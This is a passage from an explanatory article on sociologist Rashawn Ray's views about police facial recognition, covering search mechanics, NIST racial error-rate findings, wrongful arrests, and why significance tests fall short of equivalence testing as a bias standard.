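# Rashawn Ray's views on police use of facial recognition technology

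## Who Rashawn Ray is and how police search for a face

Rashawn Ray is an American sociologist who studies race, policing and inequality. He teaches at the University of Maryland and is a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation in Washington. Since 2020 he has also written and spoken about police use of facial recognition, software that compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of named photographs and suggests who the person may be. In 2020 he thought police should hold off from full-scale use until its results had been compared with those of existing methods. He worried most about the harm that errors and uneven use would do to Black Americans.

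### Career and present posts

Ray came to the subject through research on policing. He was the first head of Maryland's Lab for Applied Social Science Research (LASSR), and a study he ran in 2017 found substantial support for body-worn cameras among both civilians and officers. By 2020, he was calling the cameras an "alleged panacea" in Brookings' *5 questions policymakers should ask about facial recognition* and asking whether artificial intelligence had become the new one.

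His lab also built a virtual-reality program for training police, which he described in Brookings' webinar *Race, Artificial Intelligence, and Systemic Inequalities* on 19 June 2020. Officers work through traffic stops, domestic disputes and store robberies, and the simulated people react to the officer's words, tone and distance. The researchers changed a character's skin colour but kept the voice the same. One group of officers began drawing their guns on the characters, and interviews afterwards turned up a reason: they had worked the night before, caught a 6 a.m. flight and hardly eaten or slept. Ray said that once the team added such facts to its statistical model, the differences by region and race disappeared. He gave no sample sizes or estimates, so the story is poor evidence about officers on the street. It does explain why, in his remarks on facial recognition, he repeatedly asks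 what a system's builders left out.

Ray's lab work also gives him a stake in the matter. He told the webinar audience that police departments will usually take a "new, shiny toy" if it is free, and that developers offer it because they want the data. He said his own lab might gain from an unregulated market, but he asked for regulation anyway. One of his five questions for policymakers is whether AI can help train police, which is what his lab does. Microsoft supports the Brookings initiative that published the report, and Amazon gives Brookings general funding, though Brookings states that donations do not influence the findings. Ray criticised Amazon's face software by name in the same report, so there is no obvious sign that he deferred to donors.

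Ray's Brookings profile, *Rashawn Ray*, lists him as now a senior fellow in Governance Studies and a professor of sociology at Maryland, and includes the LASSR directorship among his past positions. According to the University of Maryland, he also leads its Social Justice Alliance, a collaboration with Bowie State University, and its Anti-Black Racism Initiative. His AIR profile, *Rashawn Ray*, lists him as vice president and executive director of the AIR Opportunity Fund, a ten-year, $225 million programme on education, work, public safety and health, and as a member of the Meta Global Policy Council, which advises the technology company.

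Brookings and AIR still list Ray as a current member of NAIAC-LE, the Law Enforcement Subcommittee of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, but this is probably out of date. The subcommittee's first report, NAIAC (2024), gives his term as April 2023 to March 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that supports the committee, had no meetings scheduled when it updated its page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* in July 2026, although it was still inviting nominations. The OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* entry lists the subcommittee as "inactive", with 2024 as its last year.

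### What he has said about facial recognition

Ray has made few direct statements on the subject, most of them in 2020. The fullest is the Brookings report, which he wrote alone. It was out by June 19, when he referred to its questions in the webinar. He also spoke there about the gap in trust between Black and white Americans, errors in software that analyses Black women's faces, and limits on how long police may use the technology.

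Ray later made several appearances on related subjects. In August 2020 he and Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, were guests on the first episode of the TechTank podcast. Brookings' *Center for Technology Innovation partners with Lawfare to launch new TechTank podcast* lists racial bias in algorithms for hiring, housing and criminal justice among the topics, but not facial recognition. On 14 September 2020 he joined a panel on phones and activism, Brookings' *Can Mobile Devices Help Translate Black Lives Matter Movement and Social Activism* (2020). In May 2021 he appeared on the podcast Technically Human with Nicol Turner Lee, who had moderated the June webinar, and they discussed the dangers of police using Silicon Valley's surveillance tools.

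Ray's co-authored work includes one relevant text, *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns*, which he published on 27 August 2026 with Rebekah Boitey, a former Brookings intern (Ray and Boitey, 2026). They write mostly about other devices, but they argue in one passage that schools should tell families when they enroll a student in a facial recognition system. Because the commentary is short and has only two authors, it is reasonable to treat its recommendations as Ray's. Brookings also lists an item of 5 March 2026 by Ray, Keon Gilbert, Keesha Middlemass, Turner Lee and Gabriel Sanchez, but the entry has no title and nothing in it connects the item with facial recognition.

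The committee papers of 2024 are longer and more detailed than anything Ray has written on the subject himself, and much weaker evidence of what he thinks. Congress provided for NAIAC-LE in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and it began work in August 2023, advising the president by way of the full committee. Its ten members came from places that seldom agree about policing:

- Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, who chaired it
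- Armando Aguilar, assistant chief of the Miami police
- Anthony Bak, head of AI at the data company Palantir
- Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation
- Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union
- Jennifer Eberhardt, a psychologist at Stanford
- Farhang Heydari, a law professor at Vanderbilt
- Benji Hutchinson of Rank One Computing, which sells facial recognition software
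- Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke
- Ray himself

In July 2024 the group issued its main paper on the subject, *Discussing a Framework for the Responsible Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (NAIAC, 2024). The members wrote that they "have not, and could not, reach consensus" on every major issue. On the disputed points they set out rival options, marked A, B and C, and credited them to "some members" or "several members" without names. In the Federal Register (2024), the government described the paper as a discussion draft and asked the public for comments. A catalogue entry at Duke University lists the paper under seven names, with Ray's last (Bambauer, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024). That suggests he was content to see it published, but it doesn't show which options he preferred.

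The subcommittee's votes don't show Ray's views either. NAIAC's *Law Enforcement Subcommittee Meeting Minutes* (2024) record seven votes at a meeting on 5 April 2024 and list Ray as "not present" for each. Bhandari and Rudin also missed all seven, so his absence is no sign of opposition. Five of the votes concerned field tests, which measure how a tool performs in real police work and are close to what Ray had asked for in 2020. Aguilar, not Ray, led the working group that was then finishing the recommendations on facial recognition. The full committee adopted the field-testing paper unanimously that September, as reported in FedScoop's *Law enforcement agencies need standardized AI field testing, presidential advisers say*, but the full committee's vote doesn't show what one member of the subcommittee thought.

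### How a police search works

A facial recognition search starts with a probe image, the picture of the unknown person. It may come from a surveillance camera, a bystander's phone or social media, and its quality is often poor. According to Ray's 2020 report, when footage was blurry, New York police instead used pictures of actors such as Woody Harrelson.

The police submit the probe image to software that holds an enrollment database, which is a set of stored photographs with names attached. These may be booking photos, driving licence photos, or pictures that a private company has gathered from the internet. The choice of database determines who can turn up as a suspect. A database of booking photos contains only people the police have arrested before, while licence photos cover most adults. Ray cites an estimate that by 2016 law enforcement had access to databases containing the faces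 of over half of American adults.

The software then compares the probe with the stored faces and gives each a similarity score. The score measures how similar two images are by that particular program's method, not the probability that they show the same person. According to NIST's *Relating 1:1 results to 1:N applications*, most systems compare the probe with every stored photograph, sort the scores, and return a candidate list of those above a threshold.

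A face search can make two kinds of error, which Biometric Update, a trade publication, defines in terms of pairs of images. A false match pairs the probe with a different person. A missed match, which engineers call a "false non-match", is a failure to link two pictures of the same person. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold, and the miss rate is the share of comparisons between pictures of the same person that score below it. Raising the threshold therefore lowers the false match rate and raises the miss rate.

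To illustrate the trade-off with made-up numbers, suppose the right person's photograph scores 0.80 and photographs of three strangers score 0.83, 0.74 and 0.61. With a threshold of 0.70, the list contains the right person and two strangers. At 0.82 it contains only a stranger, and at 0.85 it is empty. No threshold returns the right person alone, because one stranger looks more like the probe than he does.

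Police investigators often search without a threshold. NIST (2021) calls a search with a threshold of zero "investigation" and one with a higher threshold "identification". With a threshold of zero, the software returns the highest-scoring faces, up to a fixed number, however low their scores and even if the person in the probe image is not in the database. If investigators request 20 candidates from a database with one photograph per person, at least 19 will be wrong.

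So whoever reads the list has to judge the candidates. NIST (2019) notes, in discussing searches of iris images, that law enforcement typically has a human reviewer examine the candidates every time. The reviewer may reject every face or pick one as an investigative lead, information that detectives use to decide where to look. Detectives then need other evidence, such as a witness, a phone record or a failed alibi, before they have probable cause, the level of evidence that US law requires for an arrest. The subcommittee split on how much the match itself may count towards probable cause.

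The size of the database matters more than most people expect. Suppose a program makes one false match in every 100,000 comparisons, which sounds excellent, and police run a probe against 5 million photographs. The expected number of wrong candidates above the threshold is

5,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 50.

The search returns about 50 wrong candidates, plus the right person if he is in the database and the software finds him. To average one wrong candidate in every ten searches, the program would need a false match rate of one in 50 million, and the higher threshold this requires would make it miss some true matches.

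This calculation assumes that every comparison carries the same chance of a false match. If the comparisons are also independent of each other, the chance that a search returns at least one wrong face is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, where *f* is the false match rate and *N* is the number of photographs. That chance is practically 100% for 5 million photographs and about 39% for 50,000. Real faces do not fit these assumptions well, because people of similar age, sex and ancestry tend to resemble each other more than a random pair does. NIST also warns that a significant minority of search programs do not work by separate comparisons, so only a trial of actual searches will give their error rate. The figure of 50 illustrates scale and is not a forecast for any product.

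### Identification, gender classification and object detection

People arguing about facial recognition often cite evidence from software that does a different job. Identification, the task described above, produces a name. Federal departments call this family of tools biometrics, which DHS, DOJ and OSTP's *Biometric Technology Report* (2024) defines as the "automated recognition of individuals" from their bodies or behaviour.

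Gender classification software looks at one face and guesses whether it belongs to a man or a woman. It needs no enrollment database and returns no candidates, so its error rate cannot grow with the number of stored photographs, and a wrong answer does not by itself lead police to anyone. A program could be bad at gender classification and good at identification, or the reverse. The difference matters for Ray's argument because one of his most striking figures, that software misclassified Black women about a third of the time, comes from a test of gender classification.

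Object detection searches video for things rather than faces. A weapon detector, for example, raises an alarm when it finds a shape that resembles a gun. The main example in the commentary by Ray and Boitey is of this type. In 2025 such a system in Baltimore flagged a bag of chips that a 16-year-old, Taki Allen, was carrying. A school officer reviewed the alert and saw no threat, but the principal had already called the police, who pointed guns at Allen and handcuffed him. The software was not used to identify Allen, so a more accurate face search would not have helped him, but a rule against calling the police before the review is finished might have.

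## Ray's argument that errors and police use fall unequally by race

Ray made his case about race in a few paragraphs of his 2020 report and in remarks at that June's webinar. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. Facial recognition software makes more errors on Black people than on white people, and more on women than on men.
2. Police use surveillance technology more heavily against some groups than others.
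3. So the harm from errors falls mostly on people whom the police already watch too closely, and those people have good reason to distrust the technology.

The evidence on software errors is good, though the figure Ray emphasized most is the wrong one. His evidence on unequal use is weaker, and his main example does not involve facial recognition. But his conclusion depends less on the software being less accurate for some races than he suggested. If police search for members of one group more often and store more photographs of them, that group will have more false matches even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

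### The studies Ray cited

In the Brookings Institution's *5 questions policymakers should ask about facial recognition, law enforcement*, Ray cited a study by NIST, a test of gender classification, and two tests of Rekognition, Amazon's face software. As he described them, only the NIST study compared racial groups on the task police use facial recognition for.

The gender figure has caused the most confusion. Ray wrote that one study found Black women's gender "misclassified over 33% of the time". At the Brookings webinar he left out the word "gender" and said that Black women "have been misclassified about a third of the time". Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists Emphasize Importance of Addressing Biases in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2020), published the same day, reported his remark as a finding that facial recognition "misidentified over one-third of Black women", against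 1% of white men. The figure measures how often software got Black women's gender wrong, but the article's wording means that it mistook them for other people.

NIST researchers Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) had complained about this mix-up six months earlier in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. They wrote that two much-cited studies of gender classification on Black women "did not evaluate face recognition algorithms", although people were using them to condemn those algorithms. The 33% figure may show that companies sold face software without testing it properly on Black women, but it does not measure errors in police searches.

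The Rekognition tests do concern identification. Ray wrote that in 2019 the software wrongly labelled professional athletes in Boston as criminals, and that it did the same to one in five California lawmakers. Presumably it matched their pictures to other people's booking photos, since face search software does not classify people as criminals. But Ray gave no breakdown by race, and he left out the match threshold and the size of the database, which largely determine the result. At one false match per 100,000 comparisons, the rate in the earlier example, a database of about 22,000 photographs is enough to mismatch one person in five. As Ray reported them, the tests show that anyone can be falsely matched, but not that it happens more often to Black people.

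### Error rates by race in face searches

The NIST study is much stronger evidence. Grother and colleagues ran 189 programs from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, all from US government files. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In one-to-one comparisons, where the software checks whether two pictures show the same person, women had two to five times as many false matches as men. In US booking photos, false match rates were highest for American Indians and were also elevated for Black and Asian people.

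Results for searches were more mixed. NIST reported more false matches for African American women when programs searched an FBI collection of 1.6 million booking photos. But some programs showed no such gap, and those with the most equal error rates across groups were also among the most accurate.

Ray summarised all this as lower accuracy for women and for Black people. That is fair for false matches, which can lead police to an innocent person, but wrong for missed matches in booking photos, where Black faces had the lowest miss rate of any group. The researchers cautioned that this might reflect a shorter time between photographs. With poorer pictures taken at border crossings, however, software more often missed people born in Africa and the Caribbean.

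In *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), the technology think tank ITIF emphasized the exceptions. It pointed out that some highly accurate search programs had differences too small to detect, and that most programs missed Black men less often than white men. These findings are a good reply to the claim that racial gaps are built into the technology, but they are less reassuring for residents whose police department has bought one of the other programs.

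A second objection is that the gaps are large only in relative terms. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, false match rates in one-to-one tests are often more than 100 times higher for the worst-served group than for the best-served, but the absolute differences are often below 1%. The absolute difference may be all that matters for unlocking a phone, but small error rates add up in a search, which compares one face with many.

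NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) reports that one program, tested on good frontal portraits, falsely matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. Although these rates differ by only about 1.4 percentage points, police who used the program to compare a probe image with 10,000 people from the same group could expect fewer than one wrong candidate for a man in the first group and about 139 for a woman in the second.

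NIST's December 2025 update also covers searches of a database of about 350,000 people from four regions of the world. NIST measured the false alarm rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that still return somebody above the threshold. With one program, the rate for West African women was about 19 times the rate for Eastern European women. With another, rates stayed within three times the rate for Eastern European women. The database held fewer West African women than Eastern European women (10,675 against 27,994), which gave the software fewer chances to confuse West African women with one another. After adjusting for this, NIST estimated that their false match rate was about 4 times that of Eastern European women in one example and about 60 times in another. These groups are based on region of birth, so the ratios don't measure differences between Black and white Americans.

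NIST judged overall that the leading programs are very accurate and handle poor images better than they used to, but that their errors generally still fall unevenly across groups. Some developers have narrowed the gaps since 2019. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its software had reached the top tier for fairness on false positives in NIST's latest results for search programs. The company is describing its own product, but its claim is consistent with the 2019 study, which listed Idemia among the developers whose search programs had no detectable gap.

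Police often have only surveillance footage to work with, which NIST did not use in its 2019 study. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) tested computer-generated faces degraded to resemble such footage. False positive rates tended to be higher for Black people, especially Black women, and were often lowest for white men. As image quality fell, those gaps shrank, but the gaps in missed matches grew, to the disadvantage of women and of Black and Asian people. These results are suggestive at best, because synthetic faces are an imperfect stand-in for real ones.

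I put less weight on *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* (2026), which reports false positive rates of about 20% to 35% across racial groups in a baseline test.

If those are rates per pair of faces, a search of 5 million photographs would return at least a million wrong candidates, so the software can't resemble what police use. But the test does show that a single accuracy score can hide large differences between groups.

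The age of the software matters too. In slides on Rank One Computing's programs from 2017 to 2026, Grother showed broad and lasting gains in accuracy and named the use of old algorithms as a risk. If a department still runs a version from 2018, a good result for this year's version is little evidence that the department's software is accurate.

All these gaps matter less when investigators search without a threshold. Such a search returns a fixed number of candidates, so Grother and colleagues call differences in false match rates "immaterial". The outcome depends more on how well the human reviewer rejects the wrong faces. They cite evidence that people are often poor at this, and that the reviewer's race and sex interact with those of the faces to affect accuracy. Ray's argument about biased software therefore applies best to searches with a threshold. For searches without one, he would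 need to argue that reviewers are biased or careless.

### Colour-blind design

Ray blames the errors partly on how developers think about race. He told the Brookings audience that computer scientists and statisticians mostly work in a "color-blind way", believing that if they never mention race, it can't affect the result. He argued that "we have to center race in the models that we create".

His best examples are programs that make predictions from a table of facts about a person, such as the software some courts use to help decide who gets bail or parole. Ray argued that if this software considers a defendant's neighbourhood but not his race, it will be biased against Black people who live in heavily policed areas with higher recorded crime. A model that includes race can in principle correct for this. In the Brookings Institution report, he made a similar point about Chicago's software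 for predicting who would commit further crimes, writing that leaving race out "may lead to more bias than including it".

A face matcher turns each photograph into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. It has no separate input for race, so race affects its results through the faces the developer trained it on and the errors the developer tried to reduce. "Centering race" would have to mean changing those choices or testing the results by group.

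One way to make false match rates more equal is to train the software on more faces from the groups it confuses. Several programs from China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, on which most other programs did badly. NIST called this an encouraging sign for more diverse training data, though its study did not examine causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives under-representation in the training data as one possible reason for uneven false matches. Developers can also train software to equalise false match rates across groups, but NIST says they generally have not.

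Police can limit false alarms themselves by choosing a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate acceptably low for the group with the highest rate. Other groups' rates will then be at least as low, though a stricter threshold also misses more true matches. A separate threshold for each race would avoid some of those misses, but a system usually can't adjust its threshold to the person in the probe image.

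Most of these remedies require data on race, and often more photographs of Black people. A member of the webinar audience asked whether privacy laws that restrict the collection of racial data might prevent this. Dariely Rodriguez, a civil rights lawyer on the panel, answered only with regard to employers, who often have to collect such data anyway. Ray's own concerns also conflict, because software that recognises Black faces better will lead police to accuse fewer innocent Black people but will also make it easier for them to track Black protesters, which worried him just as much.

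### Unequal use by police

Ray's main example of unequal use comes from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, where activists protested in 2017 against a Confederate statue known as Silent Sam. By his account, police used geofencing on the protesters but not on the people defending the statue. Geofencing means drawing a virtual boundary on a map and collecting phone or social media data from inside it. It isn't facial recognition, because it doesn't compare an image of a face against a database. If Ray's account is right, the case shows that police can aim a surveillance tool at one side of a dispute, but not that they do so with face searches.

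Ray's remarks on Detroit are more relevant. Members of the city's civilian oversight committee called police use of facial recognition "techno-racism" because police were using unreliable software in a mostly Black city with a history of police brutality. But a city's racial makeup doesn't show whom its police search for, and Ray gave no figures on that.

The enrollment database can lead more directly to unequal harm. Where police search booking photos, each arrest can add a face to the database used in later searches. Cranmore (2025), in *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny*, quoted Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York campaign group, who said that bias in who gets arrested would make the technology disproportionately target Black, Latino and Asian people.

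Outside policing, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition between 2012 and 2020 to flag suspected shoplifters, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Staff confronted customers because of incorrect matches, and an 11-year-old girl was among those searched.

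Unequal use and unequal error multiply each other. NIST estimates the number of false alarms from who gets searched, how often the software confuses people, and who is in the database. If false matches occur only within a group, and every search is for someone who is not enrolled, the estimate for each group is

expected false matches = searches × false match rate × enrolled photographs.

In a hypothetical example, two groups are the same size. Police run 1,000 searches for members of group A and have 100,000 photographs of them, but run 2,000 searches for members of group B and have 200,000 photographs. If the software makes one false match per million comparisons in both groups, group A can expect 100 false matches and group B 400, even though the error rate is the same. If the error rate is also twice as high for group B, its total rises to 800.

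Ray's conclusion could therefore hold even if his evidence about software did not. A department could use a program with no detectable racial gap in accuracy, and most of the false matches could still be of the people it polices most. Showing that this happens would require counts of searches and enrolled photographs by race, and Ray supplied neither.

### Trust in police use

Ray also used a survey to show that Black Americans are warier of the technology. At the webinar he said that Black people were "about 33 percent less likely than Whites to trust facial recognition". The figures in his report were about 60% of white respondents and slightly over 40% of Black respondents, so the calculation is

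(60 − 40) / 60 ≈ 33%.

The gap is a little under 20 percentage points, or a little under a third of the white figure, because the Black figure was a little over 40%. If the Black figure were 42%, for instance, the gap would be 30% of the white figure.

The question was also narrower than Ray's spoken version, since respondents said whether they trusted *the police's use* of facial recognition. Ray attributed the gap to the software's errors on Black women, but the survey figures he cites can't show why people answered as they did. Nearly 75% of all respondents thought the technology identifies people accurately, and he gives no racial breakdown for that answer. Black respondents may distrust the police more than the software, which would fit his argument about unequal policing better than his own explanation of the gap does.

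### Wrongful arrests as a test of the argument

Ray did not mention any wrongful arrests based on face searches in his report or the webinar. The first such case to attract wide attention, Robert Williams's in Detroit, became public only days after the webinar. Because Ray did not build his argument around these arrests, they are a useful test of it.

Detroit police arrested at least three people after false matches: Michael Oliver in July 2019; Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020; and Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in February 2023. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the city on Williams's behalf in 2021. Yu and Wessler, two of its lawyers, recall that supporters of the technology called his arrest an unfortunate but isolated mistake.

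New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 and accused him of exposing himself to a woman in Union Square two months earlier. Cranmore reported that Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man police wanted, and that his phone's location data put him miles away. Williams said the only similarities were that both were Black men with locks. He spent two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case that July. He had been applying to become a correctional officer, and he said the arrest froze his application. The police department maintained that it never arrests anyone based solely on facial recognition.

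Both cases began with a false match, as one would expect from Ray's argument, but in New York the police also had a description that should have ruled out Trevis Williams. Better software might have spared him, but so would checking his height against the description.

The number of known wrongful arrests has grown, though sources count differently. The ACLU knew of at least seven in 2024, nearly all of Black people. The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) cited the Washington Post in reporting at least eight by January 2025. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Yu and Wessler gave the longest list, naming 14 people in about spring 2026. They say that most of the known cases involve Black people but give no exact tally by race.

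Even 14 is probably too low. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, includes Jason Vernau, who is not on the ACLU's list. Another entry, *Wrongfully arrested individuals*, includes a Nebraska man whose arrest allegedly followed a Kentucky detective's false match. Counting both would bring the total to 16. In October 2026, McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reported on wrongful arrests in Florida, at least some of which may already be on the ACLU's list.

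Black people make up roughly one in seven Americans but a majority of the people in the known cases, which fits Ray's conclusion. This pattern doesn't establish the cause, because biased software, more searches for Black suspects and photo databases that overrepresent Black people would all produce it. The cases are also few, and they come to light mainly when a lawyer or journalist takes an interest.

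Some of the newer cases involve white people. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail for bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Yu and Wessler write that detectives relied on the face search and their own comparison of the photographs, without checking whether she could have been in Maryland at the time. Police work this careless can harm anyone whose face comes up in a search, and the risk is greatest for people whose faces come up most often.

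## What Ray wants proved before police rely on a match

To address errors and uneven use, Ray wanted police to wait for evidence before relying on a match. He wanted more accurate software, a comparison of policing with and without AI, and a statistical test of bias that companies would have to pass. The test as he worded it would let some biased products through, but statisticians have a standard way to fix it.

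### The 2020 moratorium

In his Brookings report, Ray wrote that AI "should not help make decisions in criminal cases" until it becomes more accurate. He called for a moratorium on "full-scale implementation" while researchers used data from pilot studies to compare policing outcomes under AI with those under existing methods. He suggested that a third party, such as a university research centre or a firm, could do the analysis.

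Ray proposed a conditional pause rather than a ban, and he thought police should have the chance to experiment with new technology. But he didn't say how low the error rate would have to be, how long the pause should last or who could end it. It is also unclear what counts as helping to make a decision. A detective who follows up a candidate list hasn't decided that anyone is guilty, but he has used the software to choose whom to investigate. If Ray meant to rule out even investigative leads, the pilots would have to use closed cases, in which police already know the answer.

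At the June webinar, Ray used "moratorium" more loosely, to mean a limit on "when the technology is applied" and for how long. His example was a bill requiring a judge's approval for longer use. A department could obey that kind of limit without ever testing its software.

Ray had reason to doubt that departments would do the testing themselves because, in his experience, they readily accept free technology from developers who want data. He told the Brookings webinar that officers end up with a product "that hasn't been tested, that hasn't been certified" and then apply what they have learned from it to the public. He was talking about police technology in general and named no facial recognition company that had made such a deal.

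Ray's call for more pilots partly conflicts with this complaint. If companies use free trials to get into police departments, more pilots could give them that access. Outside analysis helps only if the company neither picks the analyst nor controls the results. Ray didn't ask for either condition, and he encouraged companies to work with university research centres, which include his own lab.

### The .05 standard

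Ray wanted companies to use representative samples and "produce significant results in line with academic standards" to show that their software works similarly across race, gender and combinations of the two. At the webinar he specified the .05 significance level, adding that some people prefer .01 or .001 for large datasets. He said a result at this level means "that there is no bias that's existing there".

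Statistical significance doesn't mean that. A significance test assumes that two groups have the same error rate and calculates the probability, *p*, of seeing a gap at least as large as the one in the data. If *p* is below .05, researchers call the gap significant and treat it as evidence that the groups differ. A significant gap in error rates is therefore evidence of bias. Ray presumably meant that companies should have to find no significant gap, but a company can meet that standard by running too few searches to detect one.

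Suppose a company runs 1,000 searches for members of group A and 1,000 for members of group B, all for people who are not in the database. The software returns a false match in 2 searches for group A and 8 for group B. Group B's rate is four times as high, but the company passes because Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a *p* of about 0.11. If the company runs 10,000 searches per group and gets 20 and 80 false matches, the rates are the same, but *p* falls to about one in a billion and the company fails.

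The stricter significance levels Ray mentioned would make this worse. If there were 2 false matches in one set of 1,000 searches and 11 in another, *p* would be about 0.02, so the company would fail at the .05 level but pass at .01.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026), which discusses audits of insurance prices, makes the general point that a significance test can't provide positive evidence of fairness. The test misses real violations when there is little data, and flags gaps too small to matter when there is enough.

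### Setting a tolerable gap in advance

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The regulator first sets the largest gap between groups it will tolerate, and the company must show that the true gap is smaller. Drug regulators have long used this method to check that two medicines work alike. Ray never mentioned equivalence testing, but it fits his written proposal well, since he asked companies to show that their software predicts "similarly" for different groups.

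The usual procedure is two one-sided tests. If the regulator requires group B's false match rate to be between 0.8 and 1.25 times group A's, the company has to reject, at the .05 level, both the possibility that the ratio is 0.8 or lower and that it is 1.25 or higher. In practice, the company calculates a 90% confidence interval, a range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, and checks that the whole range lies between the two limits.

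Huang and Hooker recommend three possible verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. The table applies the two rules to the results above and to a third, much larger test.

| Searches per group | False matches (A, B) | *p* | Verdict if "no significant gap" is a pass | 90% range for B's rate ÷ A's rate | Verdict with limits of 0.8 and 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2, 8 | 0.11 | Pass | 1.1 to 15 | Insufficient information |
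| 10,000 | 20, 80 | about one in a billion | Fail | 2.7 to 6.0 | Fail |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000, 5,300 | 0.003 | Fail | 1.03 to 1.09 | Pass |

The significance rule passes the company that barely tested its product and fails the one whose false match rates differ by only 6%. Equivalence testing avoids both mistakes. Ray's interest in stricter levels also makes sense under equivalence testing, because a company would need stronger evidence of similarity to meet the .01 level.

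Choosing the limits is the hard part. Brookings' *Mandating fairness and accuracy assessments for law enforcement facial recognition systems* suggests borrowing the 80% rule of thumb from US employment law, so that accuracy would differ between groups by no more than 20%. If the rule applies to the share of correct results, it is far too lenient for face searches. Software that is right 99.8% of the time for one group and 99.2% for another would pass easily, although its error rate is four times as high for the second group. The same software would fail if the rule applied to error rates.

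A margin in percentage points has the same weakness. The evaluation *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) treats a speech detector as equally accurate for two groups if the gap is within 2 percentage points, with 99% confidence. By that standard, rates of 20 and 80 false matches per 10,000 searches would count as equal.

Tight limits on the ratio between two groups' false match rates require a lot of data. Even if both groups had identical results, a company would need about 109 false matches in each to show that the ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.25. At 2 false matches per 1,000 searches, it would have to run roughly 54,500 searches per group. If the regulator allowed one group's rate to be up to twice the other's, the company would need only 12 false matches per group, or about 6,000 searches.

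Companies would also have to report false matches and missed matches separately. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes an international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, under which testers apply the same threshold to every group and measure both error rates for each.

### What happened when British police used the .05 level

Britain's National Physical Laboratory has applied a rule much like Ray's to police software. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, reports a test of live facial recognition, which checks the faces of passers-by against a watchlist. In the summer of 2022, 405 test subjects walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, and the laboratory later compared the video with about 178,000 custody photographs. By one of Mansfield's criteria, the software was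 equitable if the gap between groups was not significant at the .05 level.

The software recognised Black women on the watchlist 83% of the time and everyone else on it 90% of the time. The *p* value was .051, just above the .05 cutoff, so the result counted as equitable. The data are compatible with anything from almost no gap to one of about 14 percentage points.

The false matches were also few. At the default threshold of 0.60, the software falsely matched seven subjects, of whom four were Asian, three were Black and none were white. Mansfield found no significant imbalance. But white subjects accounted for 45% of the walks past the cameras, so if every walk had carried the same risk, the chance that none of the seven would be white is 0.55⁷, or about 1.5%. This rough figure overstates the evidence of imbalance, because it singles out white people after the results are known. Still, the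 result hardly proves that the risk was equal. At a looser threshold of 0.56, the software falsely matched 22 Black, 8 Asian and 3 white subjects, and that imbalance was significant.

Mansfield also accepted gaps that make virtually no difference in practice, which would have been a better argument. At the 0.60 threshold, he expected only about one false alert per 6,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 10,000. This reasoning is close to equivalence testing, but he didn't specify how large a gap would have to be to matter.

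This distinction soon disappeared from public discussion. ID Tech Wire summarised the finding as "bias was eliminated from the system". According to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*, London's police kept using the software and pointed to the lack of significant bias at 0.60 or above, but Peter Fussey, a British professor who has studied their trials, objected that the sample was too small to support the claim.

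British ministers still use this language about newer software. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on an Idemia program reports settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance". The chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary in a letter, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), whether police have to use those settings. A fairness result applies only to the threshold at which the software was tested, so any standard like Ray's would need to set the threshold too.

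### Samples and the review panel

Ray demands representative samples, but a random sample of 1,000 Americans would include only about 70 Black women, far too few to measure a rare error. Companies would do better to recruit equal numbers from each group, as the British laboratory did with its custody photographs. Ray probably meant something like this, since he warned against studies that don't properly include minority groups.

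He proposed that NIST set up an advisory panel to check the companies' reports, modeled on the editorial board and outside reviewers of an academic journal. Such reviewers could catch a bad sample or a misread *p* value, but they usually see only what the author sends them, so a company could run ten tests and submit the best one. NIST's existing tests are stronger here because NIST runs the software itself on photographs it chooses. The other Brookings proposal would require those tests before any company could sell facial recognition to police.

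Ray's panel would be more useful for studies of real police work, which NIST's laboratory tests do not cover. The panel would need to approve each study's plan before the study begins and see every result.

### The committee's field tests

The subcommittee's paper on field testing, published as the National AI Advisory Committee's *Findings and Recommendation* (2024), runs along similar lines, though it is joint work. It has three recommendations:

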